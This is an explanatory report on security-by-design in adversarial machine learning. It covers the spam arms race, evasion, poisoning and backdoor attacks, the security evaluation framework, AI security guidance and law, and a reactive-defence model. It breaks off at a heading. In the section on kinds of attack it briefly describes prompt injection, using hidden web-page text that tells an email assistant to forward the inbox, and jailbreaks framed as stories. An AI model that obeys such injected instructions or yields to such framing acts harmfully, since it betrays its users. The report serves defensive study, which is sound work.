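# Security-by-design in adversarial machine learning: learning from past attacks and anticipating new ones

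## What security-by-design means and what it is set against

Security-by-design is the engineering principle that developers should make a system secure from the start, before putting it into service, and should not rely on attackers being ignorant of how it works. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on programs that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, dates its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a learned filter while keeping the email readable.

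Spam filters, virus scanners and network monitors rely on classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes such as "spam" and "legitimate". Classifiers are useful for security because they can catch variants that a fixed rule would miss. But the training methods assume that new inputs will follow the same distribution as the training examples, and an attacker can deliberately break that assumption.

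### The spam arms race

The standard example is email spam. The first filters examined text, so spammers misspelled telltale words and added "good words", ordinary vocabulary that seldom appears in spam. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began in 2005 to put the whole message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. They sent large volumes of image spam through 2006 and 2007. Defenders responded with signatures, which are digital fingerprints of known spam images, and with optical character recognition, which converts pictured letters into text. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which changed the fingerprints and garbled the letters. The noise resembled that of CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep spam programs out. The next filters therefore stopped trying to read the text in images and used classifiers trained on low-level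 visual features.

After that, image spam declined, though perhaps not because of the defenders' countermeasures. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a book chapter partly by the same researchers, dates the start of the episode to 2006 and calls the cause of the decline debatable. Images took longer to generate than text and more bandwidth to send, so spammers could send fewer of them, and the technique may have stopped being profitable. The chapter adds that spammers who persisted could have imitated the visual features of legitimate images, though this would have made their files even larger. The episode is good evidence that attackers and defenders respond to each other, but it gives little reason to credit any one countermeasure with the decline.

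Biggio and Roli call this pattern a reactive arms race. An attacker studies the defence and crafts an attack that gets past it. The designer then analyses the attack and builds a countermeasure, usually by retraining the classifier on new attack samples or adding a feature, and the attacker studies that in turn. In the chapter's example, a spammer writes "che4p" for "cheap", and the designer retrains the filter on newly collected spam, which adds "che4p" to the filter's dictionary as a suspicious word. This works until the spammer tries another misspelling, and however quickly the designer responds, someone has to receive each new attack before the filter can be updated against it.

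The proactive cycle takes place before deployment. The designer identifies the relevant threats, simulates the corresponding attacks, measures the damage, devises countermeasures where the damage warrants them, and then repeats the process on the revised design. Simulating an attacker requires an adversary model, which is an explicit assumption about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) claim in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, published in a journal in 2014, that this procedure typically slows the arms race because the attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find a vulnerability. Nobody in this group claims that it ends the race.

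A designer following the proactive cycle would have asked what a spammer might do to the words of a message, and would very likely have thought of misspellings and good words. Researchers worked out attacks of this sort in 2004 and 2005. But simulating changes to the words would not have produced image spam, which moved the message out of the part of the email that the filter examined. Biggio and Roli acknowledge more generally that "unknown unknowns", attacks that nobody has thought to model, remain an open problem for the approach.

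### Kinds of attack

A designer has to anticipate different attacks depending on when the attacker interferes and for what purpose. An *evasion attack* changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. "Che4p" is one example. Another is a photograph of a laundry detergent with a barely visible change that makes a robot's vision system classify it as a cup. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

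In a *poisoning attack*, which comes earlier, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For instance, someone might send spam full of ordinary words so that a filter trained on it blocks legitimate mail. A *backdoor* is a poisoning attack that has no visible effect until a trigger appears. A road-sign classifier, for example, might work normally but misread any stop sign that carries the attacker's mark as a speed limit sign. In a *privacy attack*, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to copy it or to recover private data, such as a registered user's stored face template.

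Language models have added two more kinds of attack. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page might include, in white text on a white background, an instruction for an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, as when a user asks for bomb-making instructions as part of a bedtime story. Both are related to evasion because they happen when the model is in use. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim and the attacker is whoever wrote the hidden instructions.

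Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence. In a *black-box attack*, he can only send queries and see the answers. In a *gray-box attack*, he has partial knowledge. He might know the type of algorithm and the features it uses, for example, but have to guess at the training data. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model, since anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. An *adaptive attack* is one designed against the particular defence under test. The spammers did this when they added noise to defeat the character recognition that filters had started to run.

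### Where the principle comes from

The idea is much older than learned spam filters. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a single computer, and it convened a panel to work out how. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that no commercially available system was adequate. Their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the controls were built to contain accidents, and a hostile user with programming access could take over the machine. Anderson thought that unless a system was designed to be secure from the start, there was "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". He wanted designers to begin with an abstract model of a secure system and refine it, level by level, into working mechanisms.

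Part of his target was a practice that computer security came to know as "penetrate and patch". A "tiger team" of experts tries to break in, and programmers repair the holes that it finds. Anderson's objection is a logical one. The outcome depends heavily on who is on the team, and repairing the holes it found gives no assurance that it found them all. If the team fails to get in, the only thing one can say is that the security of the system is unknown. (In 1972 this was hypothetical, since no tiger team that the panel knew of had ever failed.)

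A designer who runs simulated attacks on his own classifier is in effect acting as a tiger team, so Anderson's objection also applies to a clean result from those attacks. The proactive cycle therefore follows his principle that security belongs at the start, but also uses much of the method he distrusted.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles that engineers still cite. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder concede that nobody had a complete method for building large general-purpose systems without flaws, so they had to rely on experience instead. Under *least privilege*, every program and user has only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage when one of them goes wrong. *Separation of privilege* means choosing a lock that needs two keys over a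 lock that needs one.

The clause about the attacker's ignorance is even older and comes from military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not require secrecy and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the rule as "the enemy knows the system". The rule is practical because an army can replace a lost key the same day, but would have to replace every cipher machine if the enemy learned the design.

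The opposite policy is *security by obscurity*, which relies on keeping details of the system from the attacker. Kerckhoffs's rule does not carry over neatly to machine learning, because a classifier has no obvious counterpart to the key, a small secret that can be changed at will. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues adopt a compromise, noting that researchers often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and how the system turns raw inputs into features. A designer may assume that other details stay secret, but has to justify each assumption. On this view, obscurity may complement security-by-design, but relying on it as the foundation is dangerous because a leaked secret can expose unanticipated weaknesses.

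### A narrow sense and a wide one

The literature uses "security-by-design" in two ways, both of which come from the same researchers. In their 2014 journal paper, Biggio and colleagues equate it with proactive work, in which the designer predicts attacks through a what-if analysis and prepares countermeasures before they occur. This approach is meant to improve on reacting to attacks that have already been observed.

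*Wild Patterns* uses a broader definition. Biggio and Roli organise the survey around three "golden rules" (know your adversary, be proactive, protect yourself) and present them as parts of one security-by-design cycle. The cycle includes reaction, since the third rule covers both reacting to past attacks and preventing future ones. They also acknowledge that reactive strategies may be more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones in some applications. A few pages later, however, they use the term "security-by-design defences" only for a subset of proactive defences, those meant to withstand a white-box attacker.

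The wide sense is more useful, and this report uses it from here on. In this sense, security-by-design has two components, learning from past attacks and anticipating new ones. It includes the patching that Anderson complained of, because a retrained filter is also a design about to be deployed, and the record of past attacks is one of the few sources of fact about what attackers do. Biggio and Roli also connect the two components when they discuss defences based on game theory, which treat designer and attacker as players with fixed objectives. They worry that real attackers may pursue other objectives, so they suggest checking, reactively, whether attackers behave as the model assumes and correcting the model accordingly. The wide sense still excludes defences that work only as long as the attacker does not know about them.

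### The scheme of defences in *Wild Patterns*

Biggio and Roli divide defences into reactive and proactive ones, and subdivide the proactive ones by how much the attacker knows.

| Family | Which attacks it addresses | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Past attacks | Timely detection of new attacks; frequent retraining; verification of decisions |
| Proactive, by design | Future attacks by someone with full knowledge of the system | Secure or robust learning; detection of attacks |
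| Proactive, by obscurity | Future attacks by someone who must probe the system to learn about it | Hiding information and randomising; detection of probing |

Time is the main constraint on reactive techniques. To detect new attacks early, defenders share reports and run honeypots, which are online services deliberately left vulnerable to collect spam and malware. They retrain the classifier on what they catch, and they can automate part of the work with software that raises an alarm when incoming data drift from the training data. Human experts then check whether the classifier's decisions are correct.

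The proactive techniques "by design" change what the classifier learns. Robust learning trains it to do well under the worst change to an input within some stated limit. The best-known related method is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs generated during training. One geometric effect of robust learning is a margin between the classes, shaped to fit the kind of change the designer had in mind. A system with attack detection instead refuses to classify any input that lies too far from everything in its training data, which in effect draws a tight boundary around each legitimate class.

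In tests on the robot vision system, which recognised 28 kinds of household object, adding the refusal rule improved resistance to small alterations to the pictures but caused some additional errors when no one was attacking. The rule stopped helping against larger alterations, even though the altered picture still looked nothing like a different object to a person. The internal features that the network computed from the picture had become indistinguishable from those of the wrong class, so the input no longer fell outside the region that the rule accepted. Biggio and Roli conclude that the weakness is in the network's deeper layers, and that only retraining or re-engineering those layers can remove it.

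A poisoned training sample has to differ from the rest of the data to affect what the model learns. Defenders can therefore look for outliers and delete them, or use learning methods that give outliers little weight.

The techniques "by obscurity" try to withhold information from the attacker. A designer can collect training data at varying times and places, choose a classifier that is hard to reverse-engineer, deny access to the model, or add randomness to its answers so that a prober gets imperfect feedback. How far randomness helps was an open question when Biggio and Roli wrote. They report that another of these techniques, gradient masking, failed. Some defences tried to hide the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output most, because evasion attackers need this information. Attackers evaded these defences by training a substitute model,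 computing the attack on it, and sending the result to the real target, where it often also worked.

*Wild Patterns* classes obscurity as a proactive defence because a designer adds it before an attack, even though security-by-design rejects obscurity. "Proactive" is therefore a broader term than "security-by-design" in *Wild Patterns*, while in the 2014 journal paper the two terms mean the same thing.

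### What counts as proactive

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) draw the line between reactive and proactive differently. In *SoK*, a review of 98 publications on attacks against network intrusion detection, they call a defence proactive if it applies while the model is training and reactive if it applies while the model is in use. By this test, cleaning up an input before the model classifies it is reactive, even if the designer installed the cleaning step years before the first attack. Retraining a filter on last week's spam would be proactive, although for Biggio and Roli it is the standard case of reaction. Vitorino and colleagues nevertheless describe security-by-design in the usual way, as a search for weaknesses through simulated attacks that lets defenders get ahead, so their review contains two ideas of acting early, during training and before an attack.

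Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, keep the ordinary meaning of "reactive" and apply it to research on adversarial examples. Most of this work defends against one threat, small changes to a single input within a fixed bound, such as a maximum change to any pixel. Because researchers have known about that threat for years, they suggest that most of the literature could be called reactive, including the adversarial training and mathematical proofs of robustness that other surveys list as proactive. They then drop the distinction and divide defences into "guards", which are placed in front of an unchanged model, and "defences by design", which alter the model, its training data or its training objective. This gives "design" another meaning, since a defence of this sort need not be secure from the ground up.

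Serban and colleagues' argument depends on who counts as having seen the attack. Researchers have demonstrated tiny, almost invisible changes to images in laboratories, but a company that deploys an image classifier may never have encountered one in use. It seems better to go by the defender's own experience. A *reactive defence* then answers attacks that the defender has already observed in use, and a *proactive defence* answers attacks that someone has predicted or simulated but that the system has not yet suffered. On these definitions, most defences against adversarial examples are proactive. Serban and colleagues still have an important point, because preparing for a well-known attack takes much less foresight than preparing for one that nobody has published.

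People call the harder case a "zero-day" attack, a term that also has two meanings. In software, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. For example, a criminal finds a bug in a document reader and sends out malicious files before the maker knows about it. Biggio and Roli use the term in this sense when they give zero-day attacks as an example of unknown unknowns. In machine learning, a zero-day attack is of a kind that the defence was neither designed for nor trained on, as the first image spam was for a filter that examined only text.

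In software, "zero-day" refers to a flaw the maker does not know about, and the term no longer applies once the maker finds out and issues a repair. In machine learning, whether an attack is zero-day depends on the defence it is used against. A ten-year-old attack with publicly available code can still be zero-day for a classifier whose designers prepared for something else. A claim that a defence withstands zero-day attacks therefore means little without knowing how much the test attacks differed from those in training.

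## The case for designing security in before deployment

Developers ordinarily test a classifier by training it on part of their data and counting its errors on the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different parts and average the results. Biggio and colleagues point out in their 2014 journal paper that such methods estimate future performance by resampling old data. Like the training methods, these tests therefore rely on what Biggio and colleagues call the *stationarity assumption*, that new data will follow the same distribution as the old. The test score applies only until an attacker starts changing his inputs.

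Data also change when nobody is attacking. The topics of legitimate email, for example, drift over the years, and the usual test for this kind of drift measures how quickly a classifier recovers. Biggio and colleagues want a security test to identify the attacks that the designer should counter before putting the system into service. Because they think nobody can forecast how many attacks will come or of which kinds, they propose a what-if analysis, which could estimate, for example, how much a spam filter's performance would fall if a spammer knew certain things about it and could change messages in certain ways. The result depends on what the designer assumes about the attacker, but it is available early enough for the designer to choose a different model.

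### The adversary model

To run a what-if analysis, the designer must specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, which together make up the adversary model. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker acts rationally, so the attacker's best strategy is the solution to an optimisation problem defined by these three parts.

The goal is a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise or minimise, such as the share of spam that passes as legitimate. Getting malicious inputs through is an *integrity* violation. In an *availability* violation the attacker makes the system turn away legitimate users, and in a *privacy* violation he extracts confidential information. Goals also range from targeted (getting one particular email past the filter) to indiscriminate (getting any spam past it). Biggio and Roli later added a distinction between attackers who want a specific wrong answer and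 those who are content with any wrong answer. This makes no difference for a two-class spam filter, but it matters for a road-sign classifier, where misreading a stop sign as "speed limit" may be more dangerous than misreading it as "no entry".

To specify the attacker's knowledge, the designer decides whether the attacker knows each part of the system: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives in response to queries. A white-box attacker knows all of them, which is the worst case. Biggio and Roli treat the resulting loss of performance as an empirical upper bound on the loss a less informed attacker could cause.

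Capability covers whether the attacker can alter training data, inputs at the time of use, or both. It also covers how many samples he controls, which features he can change, and by how much. The application limits these changes. A spammer who disguises his message must keep it readable, and a virus writer must keep the virus working. An attacker also cannot change some features without changing others.

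### From the attacker to a test set

The next step is to turn this description into data. Let *Y* be the class of a sample (legitimate or malicious) and *X* its features. Without an attack, both training and test data follow the distribution of the data the designer collected. To represent an attack, Biggio and colleagues add a variable *A*, which is true (T) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false (F) if he has not. Each class is then a mixture:

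*p*(*X* | *Y*) = *p*(*X* | *Y*, *A*=T) · *p*(*A*=T | *Y*) + *p*(*X* | *Y*, *A*=F) · *p*(*A*=F | *Y*)

The term *p*(*A*=T | *Y*) is the share of the class that the attacker has manipulated. The stationarity assumption still holds for samples the attacker has left alone, so *p*(*X* | *Y*, *A*=F) is the distribution in the collected data. The distribution of manipulated samples, *p*(*X* | *Y*, *A*=T), often has no formula, in which case the designer simulates the attack on real samples and draws from the results.

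An algorithm then builds the test set one sample at a time. It randomly chooses a class and whether the attacker has manipulated the sample, then draws a sample from the corresponding pool. If half of all emails were spam and the spammer disguised 40% of his messages, a test set of 1,000 emails would contain about 500 legitimate messages, 300 ordinary spam messages and 200 disguised ones. To simulate a poisoning attack, the designer uses the same procedure to alter the training set. Some poisoning attacks require him to generate the samples in sequence, because the most damaging next sample depends on what is already in the training data.

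The designer trains and tests the classifier on these sets, then repeats this with stronger attackers, who might change more words per message or control more of the training data. Plotting performance against attack strength gives a *security evaluation curve*. At zero strength, the curve shows the ordinary test result. The more slowly it falls from there, the more robust the classifier is to that attack.

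### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose a company must choose between two spam filters that treat legitimate mail equally well. Filter A catches 97% of ordinary spam, and 85% when the spammer changes five words in each message. Filter B catches 99% of ordinary spam but only 40% of the altered messages. B scores two percentage points higher on an ordinary test, which contains no altered messages, but A scores 45 points higher in a security evaluation where five words are changed in each spam message.

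How much the company gains or loses depends on how much of the spam is altered:

| Share of spam with five words changed | Filter A catches | Filter B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 95.8% | 93.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 69.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 40% |

B is the better filter only while fewer than about 4% of spam messages contain the change. The spammer controls that share, and once he finds that the change works against B, he has good reason to use it in every message. The security evaluation therefore favours A, even if altered messages are rare when the company chooses a filter. This conclusion depends on the attack being realistic. If changing five words made the advertisement useless, spammers would not do it, and the company would have given up two points without any benefit.

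### Results on real data

Biggio and colleagues tried the method on three applications. For spam filtering they used TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They took the first 20,000 emails in order of arrival, trained on the first half and tested on the second. The hypothetical designer chooses among eight candidate models, each combining a support vector machine or logistic regression with a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words.

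All eight are linear. Each model gives every word a weight, positive if the word points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail. It adds a constant to the weights of the words present and classifies the message as legitimate if the total is below zero. The simulated spammer knows all the weights. He can change up to a fixed number of words in every spam message, but he cannot change legitimate mail or the training data. His best strategy is easy to compute. He goes through the vocabulary from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, and obfuscates each spam-like word that the message contains and inserts each innocent word that it lacks, until he reaches the limit.

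Blocking a legitimate email does more harm than letting a spam message through, so the researchers scored the models only at settings that block at most 10% of legitimate mail, using the area under the curve of spam caught against legitimate mail blocked. Without an attack, the eight models scored nearly the same, so a designer running an ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every attack strength. But all eight scores reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, at which point every spam message in the test got through.

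The most robust model was as accurate as the others on ordinary mail, so using the evaluation to choose a model did not reduce accuracy here. This is a strong argument for running it. The absolute numbers are weaker evidence, because few spammers know every weight in a filter. The researchers also altered the lists of words that represented the emails, not the emails themselves, so the experiment does not show whether a message with 40 inserted or garbled words would still work as an advertisement.

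Another application was a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues showed that an impostor could get past it by faking only one, although many people had assumed that it would be harder to fool than a single check because an impostor would have to fake both. They took matching scores for 517 people and simulated a perfect fake by giving an impostor the real user's score on one of the two traits. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system would ordinarily accept 0.1% of impostors. It accepted 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint.

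The weakness probably arose because the system merged the two scores into one, which let an excellent fingerprint match make up for a poor face match. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock, by contrast, opens only with both keys. The researchers concede that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic, since fakes tend to be worse than the original. Still, a designer who found this weakness through analysis could change the rule for combining scores before anyone installed the system.

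In the third application, a network monitor learned what normal traffic looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It represented each packet by how often each of the 256 byte values occurred. The simulated attacker added packets with the same byte counts as his planned intrusions to the training traffic. An attacker can make such a packet by shuffling the bytes of an intrusion, and the result attracts no attention because it does no harm.

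The designer had to choose a setting that controls how closely the model fits individual training samples. The tighter setting performed slightly better without an attack. Once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, it performed worse than the looser one because it had learned to accept a small region around each planted packet. The looser setting's performance hardly changed until attack packets passed 30%. The security evaluation therefore supported giving up a little ordinary accuracy, though less than in the invented example of the two filters. A designer who was sure that no attacker could contribute even 1% of the training traffic would have had no reason to do so.

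### Choices that are cheap early and costly later

These experiments concern the choice of model, which a developer can often change later by retraining. Other choices are harder to undo, because later work builds on them or because information is lost in the meantime.

To replace a model's features after deployment, a developer has to process every training sample again, retrain the model and repeat the tests. If nobody kept the raw data, the developer has to collect new data first. Biggio and colleagues recommend choosing features that attackers find hard to manipulate. A spam filter that uses inexact matching can still recognise "che4p" as a variant of "cheap". A fingerprint system can check that the finger is alive, but if the check needs a different sensor, adding it after installation means replacing equipment at every door.

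Recording the sources of training data is also easier during collection than afterwards. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that developers who train on public data will probably discover poisoned samples only after training, if at all. It asks them to document where the data came from and recommends recording at least the source of each item, such as a web address, and the date and time they obtained it. If somebody later reports that an attacker tampered with a web page, developers can check whether the page is in their data and whether they copied it before or after the tampering. Without such a record, they would find it very hard to reconstruct one for millions of pages, since many of them would have changed or disappeared.

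Logging also needs to be set up early, because investigators cannot recover events that no one recorded. Under the code, developers should create an audit trail for the models, datasets and prompts in a system, partly to support incident response. A model's permissions are also easiest to restrict at the start, before employees and other programs come to depend on its access.

In guidelines on secure AI development published jointly with agencies in other countries, the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) asserts that secure design "will prevent costly redesigns later". It gives no figures to support this, and it acknowledges that secure design takes significant resources throughout a system's life. Some of that effort will go into defending against attacks that never happen. The cost argument is convincing for logs and records of data sources, because information that isn't recorded early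 is lost for good. It is weaker for a small filter that its owner can retrain cheaply. Neither the guidelines nor the 2014 experiments settle how often early design saves money overall.

### Official guidance

In a June 2023 speech, Lindy Cameron, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems in years to come. The NCSC recalled her speech that November, when it released the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2023) reports that 23 cybersecurity organisations put their names to the document. Anderson gave the US Air Force a similar warning half a century earlier.

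The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. At the design stage, the agencies want a provider to be confident that AI is the right tool for the task. The provider should assess the threats to the system, including how users and wider society would be affected if the AI component misbehaved, and document the resulting decisions. If the model can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider should restrict which actions it can trigger.

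Some of the advice concerns outside components, which the 2014 framework hardly covered. Many developers now build on models trained by others. The agencies advise them to treat an imported model as untrusted code and to scan and isolate it, because a model file can contain code that gives an attacker control of the computer that loads it. They also ask developers to consider security when choosing a model. A simpler and more transparent model may be preferable to a large one that is hard to interpret, and adversarial training may be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Providers have no legal duty to follow these recommendations.

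The UK code of practice, published in January 2025, builds on the guidelines and is more specific. The first four of its 13 principles concern design. Before deciding to create a system, its developer or operator must document the problem they want to solve, the security risks and the planned mitigations. They must design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They must also analyse threats, and the code recommends covering attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and attempts to recover private training data from a model's outputs. They may give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

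Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded functions. The code's example is a model that can process several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one. Each unused kind of input is another route for attackers, as attached images were for spammers.

"Must" is a little misleading here because the code is voluntary. The UK government uses "shall" for the code's requirements and "should" for its recommendations, but a company can decline to follow the code at all. The duty to "withstand" attacks also doesn't specify an attacker, an attack strength or an acceptable loss of performance. In the terms of the 2014 framework, it sets a goal for the defender without an adversary model, so two companies could both claim to meet it after very different tests.

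When it published the code, the UK government (2025) announced that it would submit the text to ETSI, a European standards organisation, as the basis for a global standard. The resulting standard, ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), was adopted on 8 December 2025. The trade association techUK traces it to both the 2023 guidelines and the UK code in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its provisions on secure design repeat those of the code almost word for word. ETSI has a separate document on assessing conformity, but the standard itself contains no threshold for how well a system must resist an attack.

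National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse EN 304 223 or publish a national version, and to withdraw any conflicting standard. This deadline does not bind developers. EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists no directive or regulation for its edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and ETSI cites the EU AI Act only for information. A customer could still bind a supplier to the standard by contract.

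### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, although its security rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Paragraph 1 of *Article 15* requires developers to design and develop these systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Under paragraph 5, the systems must also be resilient against attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

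Paragraph 5 also names the attacks. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must take measures, where appropriate, "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The paragraph does not name prompt injection or jailbreaks, though either could fall under adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The legal duty covers reaction as well as prevention, so it corresponds to security-by-design in the wide sense.

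How much resistance is "appropriate" remains open. According to the non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions should fit a system's risks and context. Similarly, designers using the 2014 framework start with the application and work out which attackers matter. But a regulator checking compliance would need to know which attacker the developer had assumed, and paragraph 5 does not prescribe one.

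The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products already covered by EU safety legislation have until 2 August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same two dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A company now designing a tool to rank job applicants may well have it in service before the duties begin, and if it leaves security until then, it will face the retrofit that Cameron warned about.

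### How much early design can achieve

Biggio and colleagues claim only that early design slows the arms race by making attacks take more effort. If they are right, the system should stay secure for longer and need less supervision. The spam experiment supports the claim about effort, since a spammer had to change more words to do the same damage to the best of the eight models. But changing enough words defeated that model too, so the experiment does not support a stronger claim that early design stops attacks altogether.

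The experiment does not measure the delay, because its simulated spammer computes the best attack at once, whereas real attackers have to discover one by probing for weeks or months, and some give up. To find out how long early design delays attackers, researchers would have to follow comparable systems in use, some designed this way and some not.

The researchers also point out limits of the method. Its results depend on the data used, so a curve drawn from one collection of email may not hold for another. The framework gives only general guidance on simulating attacks, and people who know the application must supply the details. The method also finds weaknesses without fixing them. Adding simulated attacks to the training data can help fix the weaknesses, but in 2014 the group had only preliminary results on this.

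The official documents are similarly cautious. The UK code warns that a higher risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their operators apply. The 2023 guidelines treat security incidents as inevitable and ask providers to prepare response plans, monitor their systems' inputs and behaviour after release, and share the lessons of incidents.

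## The case for learning from attacks that have happened

A defender who waits for real attacks wastes no effort on attacks that never come, but is unprepared for the first attack of each kind. Many security experts advise companies to be proactive and regard reaction as short-sighted bug-chasing. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) challenged this advice with a mathematical model in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. In their model, a defender who only reacts, but learns from all past attacks instead of overreacting to the latest one, eventually does almost as well as a defender who planned with full knowledge of the system.

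### Attack graphs and budgets

The model is set up from the viewpoint of a company's chief information security officer, who can't afford to fix every weakness. It represents the system as a graph in which each vertex is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph from a fixed starting point. Every vertex has a reward, which may be zero, and the attacker's payoff is the sum of the rewards along the path. A thief who takes over a web server and then the database behind it collects both rewards.

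The defender divides a budget *B* among the edges, giving each edge *e* an amount *d*(*e*). Each edge also has an *attack surface* *w*(*e*), which measures how hard it is to defend. The attacker's cost is the sum of *d*(*e*)/*w*(*e*) over the edges he uses. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling off a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. The attacker's profit is his payoff minus his cost.

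Spending can make an edge harder to use, which may deter the attacker, but it never closes the edge completely. This assumption suits decisions such as how many staff to assign to web applications. It fits patching a single bug less well, since a patch usually either stops an attack or doesn't.

The two sides play *T* rounds. In each round the defender commits to an allocation, and the attacker sees it and chooses a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and the attack surfaces of those edges. He never learns the rewards and knows nothing about edges that no attack has used yet. Barth and colleagues let the attacker see the allocation because they reject security by obscurity.

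### The algorithm

The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system and defends nothing. After each attack he adds any newly revealed edges to his list and gives each edge on it a weight of

*β*^(−*n*(*e*)/*w*(*e*))

where *n*(*e*) is the number of attacks that have used the edge so far and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. He then divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Because *β* is less than 1, every attack on an edge increases its weight.

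Suppose *β* is 0.8 and the defender knows of two edges, both with an attack surface of 1. Attackers have used one five times and the other once. The weights are 3.05 and 1.25, so the more frequently attacked edge gets 71% of the budget. A sixth attack on it would raise its share to 75%. The defender would move nearly all of the budget at once if *β* were near 0, and hardly any if it were near 1. Barth and colleagues set *β* by a formula that brings it closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so the defender makes large adjustments early and small ones later.

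### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 compares this defender with one who picks an allocation at the start and keeps it. For any such fixed defence and any sequence of attacks,

average profit against the algorithm − average profit against the fixed defence ≤ *B* · √(ln|*E*| / 2*T*) + *B* · (ln|*E*| + *m*) / *T*

Here *T* is the number of attacks, |*E*| is the number of edges, ln is the natural logarithm, and *m* is the average of 1/*w*(*e*) over all edges. The fixed defence can be the best one chosen with advance knowledge of every attack.

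The first term on the right comes from having to learn which edges attackers favour. It falls with the square root of *T*, so the defender needs four times as many attacks to halve it. The second term falls faster, and its *m* accounts for attacks on edges the defender left undefended because he did not know they existed. The number of edges enters mainly through its logarithm, so a much larger system is only a little harder to learn.

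With a budget of 1, ten edges and attack surfaces of 1, the bound after 100 attacks is 0.107 + 0.033, or about 0.14. After 10,000 attacks it is about 0.011.

Whether 0.14 is small depends on the attacks. If they all use the same edge, the best fixed defence puts the whole budget on that edge and costs the attacker 1 each time, so the reactive defender costs him at least 0.86 on average. If the attacks are spread evenly over ten one-edge paths, the best fixed defence costs the attacker only 0.1 on average. A bound of 0.14 then guarantees nothing, because even a defender who spent nothing would satisfy it. In that case, the guarantee becomes useful only after thousands of attacks.

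Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for attackers who care about return on attack, which is payoff divided by cost, but this guarantee takes even more attacks to reach. If all ten edges lead out of the starting point, their formula requires about 2.4 million attacks to guarantee that the attacker's return is within 10% of his return against the best fixed defence. The algorithm may get there much sooner in practice, but they also show that, apart from constant factors, no reactive strategy can guarantee faster progress in the worst case. In their example, an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two equal edges. The defender can't predict the next attack from past ones, but one edge will end up being attacked somewhat more often, and a fixed defence of that edge would have done slightly better.

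### Attackers with unknown aims

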